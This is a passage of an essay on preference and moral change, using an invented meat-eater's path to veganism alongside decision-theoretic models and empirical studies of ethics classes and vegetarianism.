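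| Extra value of meat guaranteed free of suffering | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of people like her whom evidence alone could convert | At most 60% | None |

The second row gives the clearest test because it removes Marta's uncertainty about the suffering and leaves only how bad she thinks it is. If she ate veal after touring the calf shed, she did not lack information. A shop could easily measure her willingness to pay extra for humane meat, but that would distinguish the versions poorly, because a person who thinks suffering unlikely but terrible may pay about as much as one who thinks it likely but minor.

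The last row follows from the rule that conditioning cannot raise a credence on average. If Marta's credence starts at 0.2, it has at most a 60% chance of reaching one third. No such rule limits changes in what people care about. Someone can be nearly sure that parenthood will make her care more about schools and still care no more about them today.

Marta's account of her past is also evidence, though weaker. "I had no idea" fits the learning version, and "I knew, and it didn't bother me" fits the new-aim version. But people revise their memories, and ignorance is a more flattering excuse than indifference, so a diary from last year would be better evidence.

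### How a new concern spreads to other preferences

Economists complained that an appeal to changed tastes can explain any behaviour. One way to answer them is to state exactly how a change in one preference affects the person's other preferences. Bradley's third model in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, generalised conditioning, does this while letting the person's information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all vary.

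The model works with desirability, which is how welcome it would be to learn that a claim is true. It starts from a partition, a list of claims of which exactly one is true. Let A₁ be the claim that an animal suffers for Marta's dinner and A₂ the claim that none does. For any other claim X, such as that she eats meat tonight, the two equations are

v_new(X) = [v_old(X and A₁) + v_new(A₁) − v_old(A₁)] · P_new(A₁ given X) + the same for A₂

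P_new(X) = P_old(X given A₁) · P_new(A₁) + P_old(X given A₂) · P_new(A₂)

The second equation is Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. To apply the first, Marta takes each way X could be true and adds to its old desirability the amount by which her attitude to A₁ or A₂ has shifted. She then averages the results, weighting each by how likely it now is if X is true.

For last year's Marta, a meat meal for which an animal suffered was worth 5 − 1 = 4, and one for which no animal suffered was worth 5. Only meat makes an animal suffer for her dinner, so A₁ was worth 4 as well. Now that she minds more, A₁ is worth −1. Her attitude to A₂ and all her credences are as before, so a meat meal is now worth

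[4 + (−1) − 4] × 0.8 + [5 + 0] × 0.2 = −0.8 + 1 = 0.2

When beliefs stay fixed, the equation reduces to a shorter form, which Grüne-Yanoff (2011) derives in *Preference change and conservatism*: the old desirability plus each shift in attitude, weighted by its probability given X. For meat this is 4.2 + 0.8 × (−5) = 0.2. For a plant meal the probability of A₁ is zero, so its desirability stays at 3. (Bradley's scale also keeps the desirability of whatever is certain constant. Applying that here would add the same amount to both meals and leave their order alone.)

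The rule applies only if Marta's preferences *on the supposition* that A₁ is true are the same as before, and likewise for A₂. Supposing that no animal suffers, last year's Marta preferred pork to lentils by 5 to 3, and this year's Marta should too. If she now finds all meat disgusting, even meat from an animal that lived well and died without pain, then more has changed than her attitude to suffering, and the rule doesn't apply. *The kinematics of belief and desire*, which introduced the rule but applied it only to changes that begin with a belief, mentions one way the condition can fail. A person who learns about the effects of alcohol by drinking a lot of it may find that his attitudes have changed in ways that don't follow from what he learned. The same could happen to someone who learns about slaughter by doing it for a living.

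Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that, for any two states of mind, there is *some* partition on which generalised conditioning leads from one to the other. The model therefore excludes particular changes only after we have said which attitudes the experience altered directly, and we need evidence from outside the model for that.

The rule can also allow more than one outcome. Grüne-Yanoff's example is a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and who then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three different rankings would make her preferences consistent again, and Bradley's model doesn't determine which one she adopts. Grüne-Yanoff favours a principle of conservatism, which says that a person should change no more of her preferences than necessary. Revising preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of past thinking, and people's plans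 and sense of who they are depend on some stability. A rival model by Sven Ove Hansson incorporates this principle by keeping the number of reversed comparisons small.

Moral change fits this principle awkwardly. Suppose Marta used to rank pork above fish and fish above lentils, and now prefers lentils to pork. She could rank fish first, then lentils, then pork, which reverses two of her old comparisons, or lentils first, then fish, then pork, which reverses all three. If we only count reversals, the first revision is better, and Marta should go on eating fish. But if she gave up pork because of suffering, and thinks that fish suffer too, though less than pigs, the second ranking makes more sense. Grüne-Yanoff's principle lets people drop a preference when they have better reasons against it, but then Marta's ranking follows from her reasons, and counting reversals adds little.

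### Preferences that depend on what a person attends to

Dietrich and List explain Marta's change differently. In their model, an option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. These make up the person's motivational state. Marta's preferences are based on a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same. When a property starts or stops motivating her, her preferences can change without any new information.

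Suppose that three properties can motivate Marta: an option tastes good (worth 2), it is cheap (worth 3), or an animal suffered for it (worth −6). Suppose also that she knows for certain which options involve suffering. Factory-farmed pork is tasty and cheap but involves suffering. Pork from a well-run farm is tasty and free of suffering but expensive. Lentils are cheap and free of suffering but not tasty. Each option's value is the sum of the values of its properties that currently motivate her.

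| Properties that motivate Marta | Factory-farmed pork | Well-run farm's pork | Lentils | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, price | 5 | 2 | 3 | Factory-farmed pork |
| Taste, price, suffering | −1 | 2 | 3 | Lentils |
| Taste, suffering | −4 | 2 | 0 | Well-run farm's pork |
| Price only | 3 | 0 | 3 | Factory-farmed pork or lentils |

Last year Marta was in the first row, and now she is in the second. If a pay rise stopped her from thinking about prices, she would move to the third and eat pork again, with the same concern for pigs. If she lost her job and could think only about money, she might go back to factory-farmed pork, although the model also allows her to choose lentils. Attention to one property can displace attention to another. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States. He suggested that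 people who think about the money may lose sight of the good they are doing.

Adding up values is a special case, and Dietrich and List derive it from two assumptions when at least three dimensions can matter and each varies continuously. First, a person is indifferent between options that do not differ in any property that motivates her. Second, a newly motivating property can change her preference between two options only if they differ in it. (The official version of the second assumption is slightly weaker.) Neither lentils nor the well-run farm's pork involves suffering, so Marta's preference between them should not change when suffering begins to matter. In the table, lentils score 3 and that pork scores 2 both before and after. Suppose instead that Marta used to buy the well-run farm's pork as a treat, and gave it up on the day she gave up the other kind. Then suffering cannot be the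 only property that began to motivate her, and she may also object to killing.

One objection is that the model can explain any choice Marta makes by saying that the right property caught her attention. Dietrich and List reply that it makes testable predictions once someone states which motivational states are possible, which situations bring them about, and how the person weighs the properties. Even one of these assumptions can yield a prediction. If no more than three properties can motivate Marta at once, and each is either present or absent, she can sort all foods into at most eight levels of preference, because three properties combine in eight ways.

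It is also unclear whether Marta's aims changed at all. The −6 was already in her weighing relation last year, when suffering did not motivate her, and Dietrich and List allow it to be merely a disposition to react in a certain way if the property becomes salient. A defender of the fixed objective could say that the weighing relation is her real objective and that she had merely failed to attend to part of it. As with a supposed hidden value, this claim needs some evidence from last year. If she used to watch livestock lorries go by and felt nothing, she was attending fully to the property and it still carried no weight. In that case, no shift of attention could make her vegan. Her weighing relation would have to change, and the model has no rule for that.

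### Changes that present aims cannot choose

If some changes do reach a person's fundamental aims, can she choose them for good reasons? In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of choosing fails for experiences that both teach a person something she could learn only by having them and change her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. A would-be parent cannot imagine what it will be like for her, so she cannot give that outcome a utility. She also cannot tell whether to go by her present preferences or her later ones. In Paul's view, surveys of parents don't solve this because they are too coarse to predict how a particular person will find parenthood. Paul proposes that people instead ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

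Marta's case fits only in part. She knows what lentils taste like and can try being vegan for a month, but she may not be able to imagine looking at a Sunday roast and seeing a dead animal. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson have objected, however, that experience is only part of what makes an outcome good or bad, except for people who care about little besides how things feel. This objection is especially strong for moral change. Marta's reason for giving up pork is what happens to pigs, and she can find out about that without knowing how it will feel to be vegan.

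Richard Pettigrew has the strongest reply to the first half of Paul's argument. He treats a person's uncertainty about how much she will value an outcome as one more uncertainty to average over. Suppose that, among former meat-eaters who once resembled Marta, a quarter say a vegan dinner is worth 1 to them and three quarters say 4. Marta's expected value for a vegan dinner is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25. Yoaav Isaacs objects that this requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which ordinary decision theory does not supply. Still, people do learn from others who have already been through an experience. Mathony and Messerli found that forecasts of happiness are about as inaccurate for ordinary events as for transformative ones, which suggests that transformative events are not especially hard to forecast.

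It is harder to say whose preferences should count. Isaacs argues that a person should maximise expected utility according to her present preferences, so last year's Marta should avoid anything that would make her vegan. Pettigrew disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person as something like a committee of her past, present and future selves, and says she should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. The weights depend partly on how closely the selves are connected.

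Suppose last year's Marta is sure that she will soon come to care about pigs, whatever she does, and must decide now whether to order a year's supply of pork. Her past and present selves value a meat meal at 4.2, and her future self values it at 0.2. If her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the weighted value of a meat meal is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 2.6. All three selves value a plant meal at 3, so she shouldn't order the pork. The same holds whenever her future self's weight is more than 0.3.

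Now suppose she can choose whether to change. If she stays as she is, no self will ever object to her dinners, and every self who exists will value them at 4.2. If she changes, she will eat meals that every self values at 3. So if the average counts only the selves who will exist, it favours not changing. Pettigrew's method gives a person reason to respect the values she is going to have, but in this example it gives her no reason to acquire them. The method also needs one scale for all her selves, and someone could dispute whether a meat-eater's 4.2 and a vegan's 3 measure the same thing.

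In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value that they can't yet fully appreciate, such as someone who wants to love classical music but for now finds it dull. She calls their reasons proleptic, because they anticipate a value the person has only begun to grasp. An aspiring Marta might spend her Saturdays at an animal sanctuary because she suspects that her vegan friends notice something about pigs that she misses. She isn't there just to please her friends, and she doesn't yet care enough about pigs to go for their sake. On Callard's account, her reason comes from the value she is approaching, even though she couldn't yet state it properly.

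An old aim is a good explanation of Marta's first few Saturdays at the sanctuary. She already wants to care about what deserves caring about, and she goes because she trusts her friends' judgement. But if she ends up caring about the pigs whether or not she still trusts her friends, the old aim has led her to a new one, just as a wish to do right might.

### Making an old aim definite

Perhaps Marta's old aim neither covered pigs nor excluded them. Last year she would have said that one shouldn't be cruel, but she had never worked out what that required of her at the butcher's counter. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle from the mid-1970s, David Wiggins points out that much deliberation is about what would count as achieving an end, rather than about the means to it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to decide what would count as one before he can look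 up trains. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson argues that people can reason this way about their ultimate ends. They specify an end by adding detail about what it requires, when, and towards whom, and they judge the result by how well it fits with everything else they accept.

In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe what they call consistency reasoning, in which a person notices that she reacts differently to two cases that seem alike and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. Marta reported her neighbour for keeping his dog on a short chain, but she eats pork from sows that live in narrow crates. She might say that the dog is a pet, but she would also object to someone chaining a stray. She might say that pigs are less intelligent, but she wouldn't excuse the neighbour if his dog were unusually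 stupid. She might say that pork is useful to people, but she would be horrified by a farm that kept dogs in crates for their meat. Each difference she proposes conflicts with her own judgement about another case.

At this point consistency requires her to change something, but it doesn't determine what. She could extend her concern to pigs, decide that she had been sentimental about the dog, or stop halfway and boycott only farms that use crates. Which of these she finds acceptable will depend partly on how strongly she feels about the dog, the company she keeps, and how much she likes bacon.

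Decision theory offers a precise way to ask whether this is a third account of moral change or one of the first two under another name. *The kinematics of belief and desire* uses a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions to represent a person who has not made up her mind, with one pair for each way she could settle her opinions given her present state of mind. Suppose last year's Marta had settled only that the weight of a pig's suffering lay between 1 and 6. At a weight of 1, meat scores 4.2 and plants score 3. At 6, meat scores 0.2 and plants still score 3. In that case she had no settled preference between the two meals, and ate pork out of habit. When she reasons her way to a weight of 6, she discards the other possibilities. If instead her old range ran only from 0 to 2, a weight of 6 lies outside it, and she has replaced her old attitude.

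A distinction from online discussions of AI helps sort these cases. A person may *replace* a value with one that conflicts with it, *develop* a value alongside those she already has, or *refine* a value by making it more detailed.

| Kind of change | Cost of a pig's suffering last year | This year | The new diet by last year's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 6 | Loses 1.2 a meal |
| Development | 0: pigs did not come into it | 6 | Loses 2 a meal |
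| Refinement | Unsettled, from 1 to 6 | 6 | Anything from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 2.8 |

The original distinction counts all three as genuine changes of value, provided that the person could have gone another way. If she couldn't have, the new value was already contained in the old one. In the case of specification, if Marta's old aim and her other commitments left her only one acceptable way to be consistent, she found out what she had been committed to all along, and the fixed-objective account is right. If they left her several, her old aim did not determine where she ended up, and part of her present aim is new. On the definitions used here, that case belongs to the changed-objective account, which requires only that the fundamental aims change in part.

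Refinement still differs from the other two kinds. A year ago, Marta would have had a settled reason to resist having her values replaced, but she had no settled reason to resist having them refined, because some of the ways she could have made up her mind favoured the new diet and others opposed it. This may be why people who change in this way often say both that they have changed and that they are only now living by what they always believed.

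This description is weak where it claims that last year's aim was unsettled, which is easy to say in hindsight. If the aim was unsettled, there should be some sign of it from the time, such as hesitation at the butcher's or a rule against eating rabbit that she couldn't explain. If she ate pork for ten years without a qualm and could say why pigs didn't matter, her view was settled, and she has since given it up. One could also put the comparison between the dog and the sow to many people who think as she did last year. If nearly all of them extended their concern to pigs, that would suggest the old aim left little choice. If some did, some objected only to crates and others decided they had cared too much about dogs, the aim was open, and those who became vegan added something to it.

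## Students taught the ethics of eating meat

Marta is invented, but researchers have presented the case against eating meat to hundreds of real students and then checked what they bought for lunch. If students buy less meat after such a lesson, there are at least four possible reasons. They may have learned something about farms. They may have already known it but started paying attention to it, as in Dietrich and List's model, where a property of an option can start to motivate someone. They may have started to give animal suffering more weight. Or they may have gone along with their teachers and classmates.

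Students changing because they learned new information would support the fixed-objective account, while students coming to weigh suffering differently would support the changed-objective account. The effects of attention and social pressure are harder to assign to either account, since a student who copies her friends may only be acting on an existing wish to fit in.

### Two experiments in Riverside

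Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that people's enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other groups studied an article by Singer himself on giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Each group met for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a film on their topic at home.

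Two of the researchers, Singer and Bradford Cokelet, expected the meat group to buy less meat. A third, Eric Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat bad but reported eating it about as often.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 (the price of a cheeseburger) contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45% in the meat group and still 52% in the charity group. The effect lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading. The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant and found no effect there, with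 10% of the voucher users in each group choosing a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

All the teaching assistants who taught the meat classes in the study were vegetarians, and the film contained footage from factory farms, so either the assistants' example or the footage might have caused the whole effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these influences. All 730 students read Rachels, and about half also watched the film in class, which left them 39 minutes for discussion instead of 50. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. At the end of the class, the assistant left the room and students could draw a doodle on a form to pledge anonymously that they would eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.

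| | Reading and discussion | Reading, discussion and film | Students not on the courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called eating factory-farmed meat unethical | 37% before, 56% after | 35% before, 51% after | Not asked |
| Pledged to avoid it for a day | 41% | 36% | Not asked |
| Purchases containing meat | 29.8% before, 25.1% after | 29.6% before, 20.9% after | 30.7% before, 30.4% after |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 containing meat | 50.0% before, 46.8% after | 51.4% before, 36.7% after | 52.0% before, 53.0% after |

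The film had no detectable effect on opinions or pledges. Meat purchases fell further among students who saw it, but the receipts came from only 113 students across the two groups, so it is hard to say how much the film added. After allowing for differences between individual students, Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimated that the lesson cut the odds of a meat purchase by 32% with the film and 23% without it, but the margins of error overlap almost completely. The receipts end in January 2020, about two months after the classes. The researchers had hoped to look for effects lasting a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it.

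The opinion figures in the second study have no control group, so some of the change might have happened without the lesson. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, a randomised trial among French university students, reports a similar change in its control group. Students who pledged to eat less meat cut down more than the control group during the challenge, but three months later both groups had reduced their consumption by the same amount. The 14-percentage-point gap between the two groups in the first Riverside study is better evidence that the lesson changed opinions.

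### What the lessons changed

The Riverside questionnaires covered only whether students thought eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether they planned to avoid it, and whether they thought they should feel guilty about eating it. Neither included a question about whether farm animals suffer, or how much. Like Marta's meals, the answers don't show whether students came to think suffering more likely or to care more about it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues thought most of the students had probably already heard arguments for and against vegetarianism. That makes new information a less likely explanation, but students may have known the arguments without knowing much about farms.

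In the second study, students bought less meat even without a vegetarian teacher to imitate. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among students with vegetarian teaching assistants, and from 28% to 23% among the others. Classmates may have mattered more, at least for the pledge. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another, and one assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A wish to please the researchers would not explain everything the students did, because in the first study those who had read Singer on charity were slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than those who had read about meat.

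The link between what students said and what they bought was weak. In the first study, their agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical accounted for less than 2% of the variation between them in how often they bought meat. The second study allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall in purchases a change of opinion could explain. After the lesson, 20% of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% of purchases by the others. The share of students who called it unethical had risen by 17 percentage points. Even if their opinion caused the whole gap of 6 points, that rise would have lowered meat purchases by only

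0.17 × 6 ≈ 1 percentage point,

and they fell by almost 7. For purchases of at least $4.99, the same calculation explains 2.6 points out of 9. These figures are probably too low, because one question is a noisy measure of opinion and a student may become more certain of a view she already held. Still, it seems that much of the change in behaviour did not come from students changing their minds about whether eating meat is wrong.

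Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two other ways the change could have happened. A student who already thought that eating meat was wrong might have made a definite plan to choose the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. Another might have found ham less appealing without changing any belief or making any plan. The first student's aims may well not have changed. The second student's change is hard to call moral unless her new distaste comes at least partly from concern for the pig.

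Of the 133 students in the first study who made at least five larger purchases after the class, only one seems to have given up meat completely. The overall fall came from many students buying somewhat less meat. The calculation for Marta predicted an abrupt switch, but it compared only one meat meal with one plant meal. In a canteen, a student might prefer a burger to a salad by 2, but a chicken sandwich to a hummus sandwich by only 0.2. If the expected cost of eating meat rises by 0.3, she will switch to the hummus sandwich but keep eating burgers. That rise could come from her credence that the animal suffered increasing from 0.2 to 0.25, with the cost of its suffering fixed at 6, or from the cost increasing from 1 to just under 1.4, with her credence fixed at 0.8. A partial reduction is therefore compatible with both accounts.

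### A talk about climate and health

The effect of a different lesson may have lasted much longer. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) analysed more than 100,000 meals that students chose over three years. Students randomly assigned to a talk on meat and climate change reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal.

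Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the original trial, which covered 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half of the classes heard a talk of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, while the other half heard about economic inequality. In the first group, meat fell from about 58% to about 54% of lunch and dinner purchases. In the control group, it stayed at 65% to 67%, so the groups differed before the talk, presumably by chance.

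Accounts of the first year conflict. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat purchases slowly returned to roughly their earlier level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, which summarises the trial, reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but remained statistically significant through the whole academic year. The three-year analysis probably deserves more weight because it covers more than twice as many meals as the original, but the disagreement is a reason to treat its result with some caution.

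If the effect did last three years, neither a brief spell of attention nor the mood of one classroom can easily explain it. Habit could explain it, since a student who finds a vegetarian dish she likes may keep ordering it after she has forgotten the talk. New information is also a more plausible explanation here than in Riverside. Most people want to be healthy, and many students were presumably already worried about the climate, so learning that meat is bad for both would give them a reason to eat less without any change in their aims. But for the same reason, we can learn little about moral change from the trial. A student who eats less beef to protect her heart hasn't changed her moral views, and because the talk combined climate with health, we don't know which persuaded the students.

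### How meat becomes a moral issue

Receipts show what students bought but not what they were thinking. Psychologists call it moralisation when people come to see something morally neutral as a moral matter. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies that followed this process as it happened, each by questioning the same people several times.

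The first study followed 611 students on a psychology course in Toronto whose professor often discussed animal suffering. In the second, 239 American meat-eaters spent roughly a month watching videos about the suffering of farm animals. The third repeated this with 350 people who ate meat frequently and had said at the start that doing so was "not at all" immoral.

Feinberg and colleagues expected some forces to push people towards seeing meat as a moral issue and others to pull them back. Emotions such as guilt, disgust and outrage at eating meat pushed people towards this view, as did sympathy for the animals and the belief that they suffer. Linking meat to moral principles people already held, which Feinberg and colleagues call "moral piggybacking", also pushed them towards it. Enjoying the taste of meat pulled people back, and there was some evidence that thinking of meat-eating as natural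 did too.

In the third study, Feinberg and colleagues entered all the significant predictors into one statistical model. Only moral piggybacking and emotions about eating meat still predicted moralisation. Once these two were accounted for, believing that animals suffer had no detectable association with moralisation. This might mean that information changes people's moral views only when it stirs their feelings or connects with a principle they hold.

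In moral piggybacking, a person applies an old principle to a new case, which seems to fit the fixed-objective account. To measure it in the first study, students were asked how far the professor's remarks led them to think about their own values and about moral values in general. They weren't asked which principle they had in mind or whether it had already covered pigs. A student who had always opposed cruelty to all animals could therefore give the same answer as one who had only just decided that her principle covered pigs, though the second student may have made a vague aim more definite.

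The evidence about emotions is just as hard to interpret. If guilt at eating meat made people see it as wrong, they may have acquired a new concern. But people usually feel guilty because they already think they have done something wrong, so the guilt may instead result from moralisation. People's emotions in one questionnaire generally predicted how far they would moralise meat by the next, which is some evidence that the emotions came first. Feinberg and colleagues suspect that emotion and moral piggybacking reinforce each other.

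The best evidence for old aims comes from questions that people in the third study answered before they saw any videos. Those who based their morality more on avoiding harm were more likely to moralise meat later. So were those who considered traits such as kindness and generosity central to their sense of self, and each extra point on that five-point scale nearly tripled the odds. The fixed-objective account partly passes the prediction test here, because Feinberg and colleagues measured these commitments before people's views changed. But the same people had just said that eating meat was not at all immoral. Their concern about harm may have been incomplete, or they may not have connected it with eating meat.

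Most participants didn't come to see meat as a moral issue. In the second study, 57 of the 239 steadily moralised it, while 136 moved slightly in the opposite direction. In the third, only 46 of the 350 showed a clear rise. Feinberg and colleagues interpret the downward movement as resistance to pressure, though in the second study it averaged only about 0.05 of a point per questionnaire, compared with a rise of 0.41 among those who moralised. Resistance would fit the idea that people protect their present aims from change, but people also resist information that would require them to give up something they enjoy. The studies had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the movement in either direction the videos caused. They also measured what people intended to eat rather than what they ate.

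### How large the effects are

Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only studies that measured consumption, rather than attitudes or intentions, at least a day after the intervention began. The pooled effect was a standardised mean difference of 0.07, which means that the treated and untreated groups' averages differed by 0.07 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If people's weekly number of meat meals has a standard deviation of 5, this is about one meat meal fewer every three weeks. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated an effect of 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

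The Riverside results are roughly consistent with this. In the first study, meat fell from 28.1% to 24.8% of all the meat group's purchases, including snacks and drinks. If we treat each purchase as a separate yes-or-no event, the standard deviation is about 45 percentage points, so the effect is 3.3 ÷ 45, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The larger fall in the second study comes to about 0.15.

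Earlier reviews had found much larger effects, and Green and colleagues think this is largely because those reviews accepted weaker evidence. Of the ten largest effects in one previous meta-analysis, nine were on attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a study without random assignment. Some of the studies that Green and colleagues accepted still relied on self-reported consumption, which is unreliable because people may say what they think researchers want to hear. Intentions can also differ widely from behaviour. After the lesson, some Riverside students said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, but receipts showed that 32% of their later purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat.

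Appeals to animal welfare had a pooled effect of only 0.03, compared with 0.09 for appeals to the environment and 0.08 for appeals to health. Perhaps information works best when it serves an aim people already have, such as staying healthy. But the studies differed in their participants and methods, and many combined several appeals, so the comparison is only suggestive. Interventions aimed only at red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25. Green and colleagues suspect that many people replaced beef with chicken or fish, as some health advice recommends. That switch would make sense for someone protecting their heart, but it would work against the aim of sparing animals, because it takes many more chickens than cows to provide the same amount of meat.

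Social pressure may be about as effective as argument. Studies that used psychological methods without explicitly arguing against meat, most often by telling people that vegetarian dishes were popular, had effects similar to those of studies that did argue against it. Combining the two approaches made little difference.

These averages may need revision. In *Can we do useful meta-analysis?*, Reinstein (2025) calls the work of Green and colleagues ambitious and useful, but reports that two evaluations identified important limitations. The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, commissioned both evaluations.

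### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell the four explanations apart, an experimenter would first ask students what they believe about farms, and whether they would eat meat from an animal they *knew* had suffered. The experimenter would then randomly assign each student one of five lessons: corrections of her factual mistakes, reminders of facts she had got right, an argument with no new facts about farms, a truthful report that other students were eating less meat, or a class on an unrelated subject. Receipts would show what each student bought over the following year.

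| Explanation | Lesson that should reduce meat purchases | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Corrections of mistakes | Students who were already well informed change little |
| Attention | Reminders of known facts | The effect fades and comes back with another reminder |
| A new weight on suffering | An argument without new facts | Students who would have eaten meat from an animal they knew had suffered now refuse it |
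| Social pressure | A report about other students | The effect is strongest when students eat together |

None of the trials above had all these groups. The second Riverside study came closest, because it varied the film and compared teachers with different diets, but every student received both the facts and the argument. Jalil and colleagues' talk also combined facts with reasons to act on them. In the studies by Feinberg and colleagues, people reported their beliefs and emotions separately, but everyone in a given study received much the same material.

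Even the full experiment would not show why a student starts refusing meat from animals she knows have suffered. She may have come to care about the animals, or she may have always wanted to do what is right and become more confident that their suffering matters morally. To help distinguish the two, researchers could give her a good argument a year later that it doesn't matter. If she accepts the argument and goes back to eating pork without regret, she was probably following her beliefs about what is right. If she accepts it but still can't bring herself to disregard the pigs, she probably cares about them for their own sake.

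## People who stay vegetarian, people who lapse, and people who look away

Hardly any of the Riverside students gave up meat completely, so we can't learn from their receipts what happens to people's preferences after they do. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) compared people who turned against meat on moral grounds with people who did so for their health. In 1987 they advertised at the University of Pennsylvania and a nearby natural-food shop for people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. Of the 103 people whose answers they analysed, 36 initially had moral or ecological reasons but no health reasons, and 26 had health reasons but no moral or ecological ones.

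Participants rated 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat, said which of nine animal foods they would eat, and rated meat's taste, smell, texture and appearance. One of the three questions about disgust asked them to imagine a soup they liked and say how much they would like it after a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, fell in.

| | Possible scores | Moral reasons first | Health reasons first |
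|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the 20 reasons | 20 to 100 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Disgust at meat | 1.5 to 13.5 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Refusal of animal foods | 9 to 27 | 23.8 | 19.9 |
| Liking for taste, smell, texture and appearance | 4 to 36 | 13.4 | 15.5 |

Rozin and his co-authors had expected the moral group to like the taste and smell of meat less, but the difference in the last row was not statistically significant. With so few people, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Both groups mildly disliked meat, with averages below 4 on a nine-point scale whose midpoint is 5, but nobody had asked them how much they liked it before they changed their diet.

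Leong, Chan and colleagues plan to repeat the study with 830 American vegetarians and vegans (*On the moralization of vegetarianism and differences between health and moral vegetarians*). Nuijten (2025) accepted the plan in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism* before the team had collected any data, and no results seem to have appeared since. While preparing the plan, the team recalculated the difference in foods refused and found it was not significant. The printed figures may be wrong. They give the moral group a standard deviation of 9.6, but scores that run from 9 to 27 and average 23.8 can't have a standard deviation much above 7. If 9.6 is a misprint for 3.6, the difference is significant.

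### Disgust as a new preference

Suppose that Marta, a year after becoming vegan, finds the idea of eating meat disgusting. The taste of pork is still worth 5 to her and an animal's suffering still counts 6 against eating it, but disgust now takes off another 3 whenever she eats meat. Before, she would have gone back to eating pork from certain farms if a reliable inspector had assured her that their pigs lived and died without suffering. With the disgust, pork from those farms is worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to her, less than plants, so she stays vegan. Part of her refusal no longer depends on what she believes about suffering.

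The soup question tests for this kind of aversion. A drop of meat broth makes practically no difference to any animal, so a person who objected only to animal suffering would have little reason to like the soup less. Rozin and colleagues found that the more strongly people agreed with moral reasons for avoiding meat, the more the drop put them off, even after controlling for their health reasons.

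A defender of the fixed objective can reply that Marta always disliked things connected with wrongdoing. Many people wouldn't want to sleep in a bed where someone had been murdered, however clean the sheets. Once Marta believes that farmers wrong pigs, the same dislike extends to pork. If so, her disgust should fade when she comes to believe that nobody wronged the pig. If the disgust persists, she has a new fundamental preference, whatever first caused it.

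Vegetarians' disgust at meat usually seems to come after the decision to give it up. Rozin's team cite a 1989 study of vegetarians by Paul Amato and Sonia Partridge, in which only 12% gave dislike or repulsion as a reason for becoming vegetarian. Nearly half had cravings for meat, which typically faded, and some former meat lovers came to find the smell nauseating. In a survey of 945 adults reported in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (Fessler, 2003), people who were more easily disgusted ate more meat. They should have eaten less if disgust generally came first and moral reasons later. But Malcolm Hamilton, who interviewed vegetarians and meat-eaters for a 2006 study, concluded that meat can provoke revulsion independently of any ethical concern, and that ethical concern then makes the revulsion stronger.

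### Going back to meat

People who return to meat are hard to count because many who call themselves vegetarian never entirely stopped eating it. Leong and colleagues cite three national surveys in Finland, covering 24,393 adults, in which 3.3% identified as vegetarian. Based on what they reported eating, 80% of these did not follow a vegetarian diet, though they ate less meat than other people.

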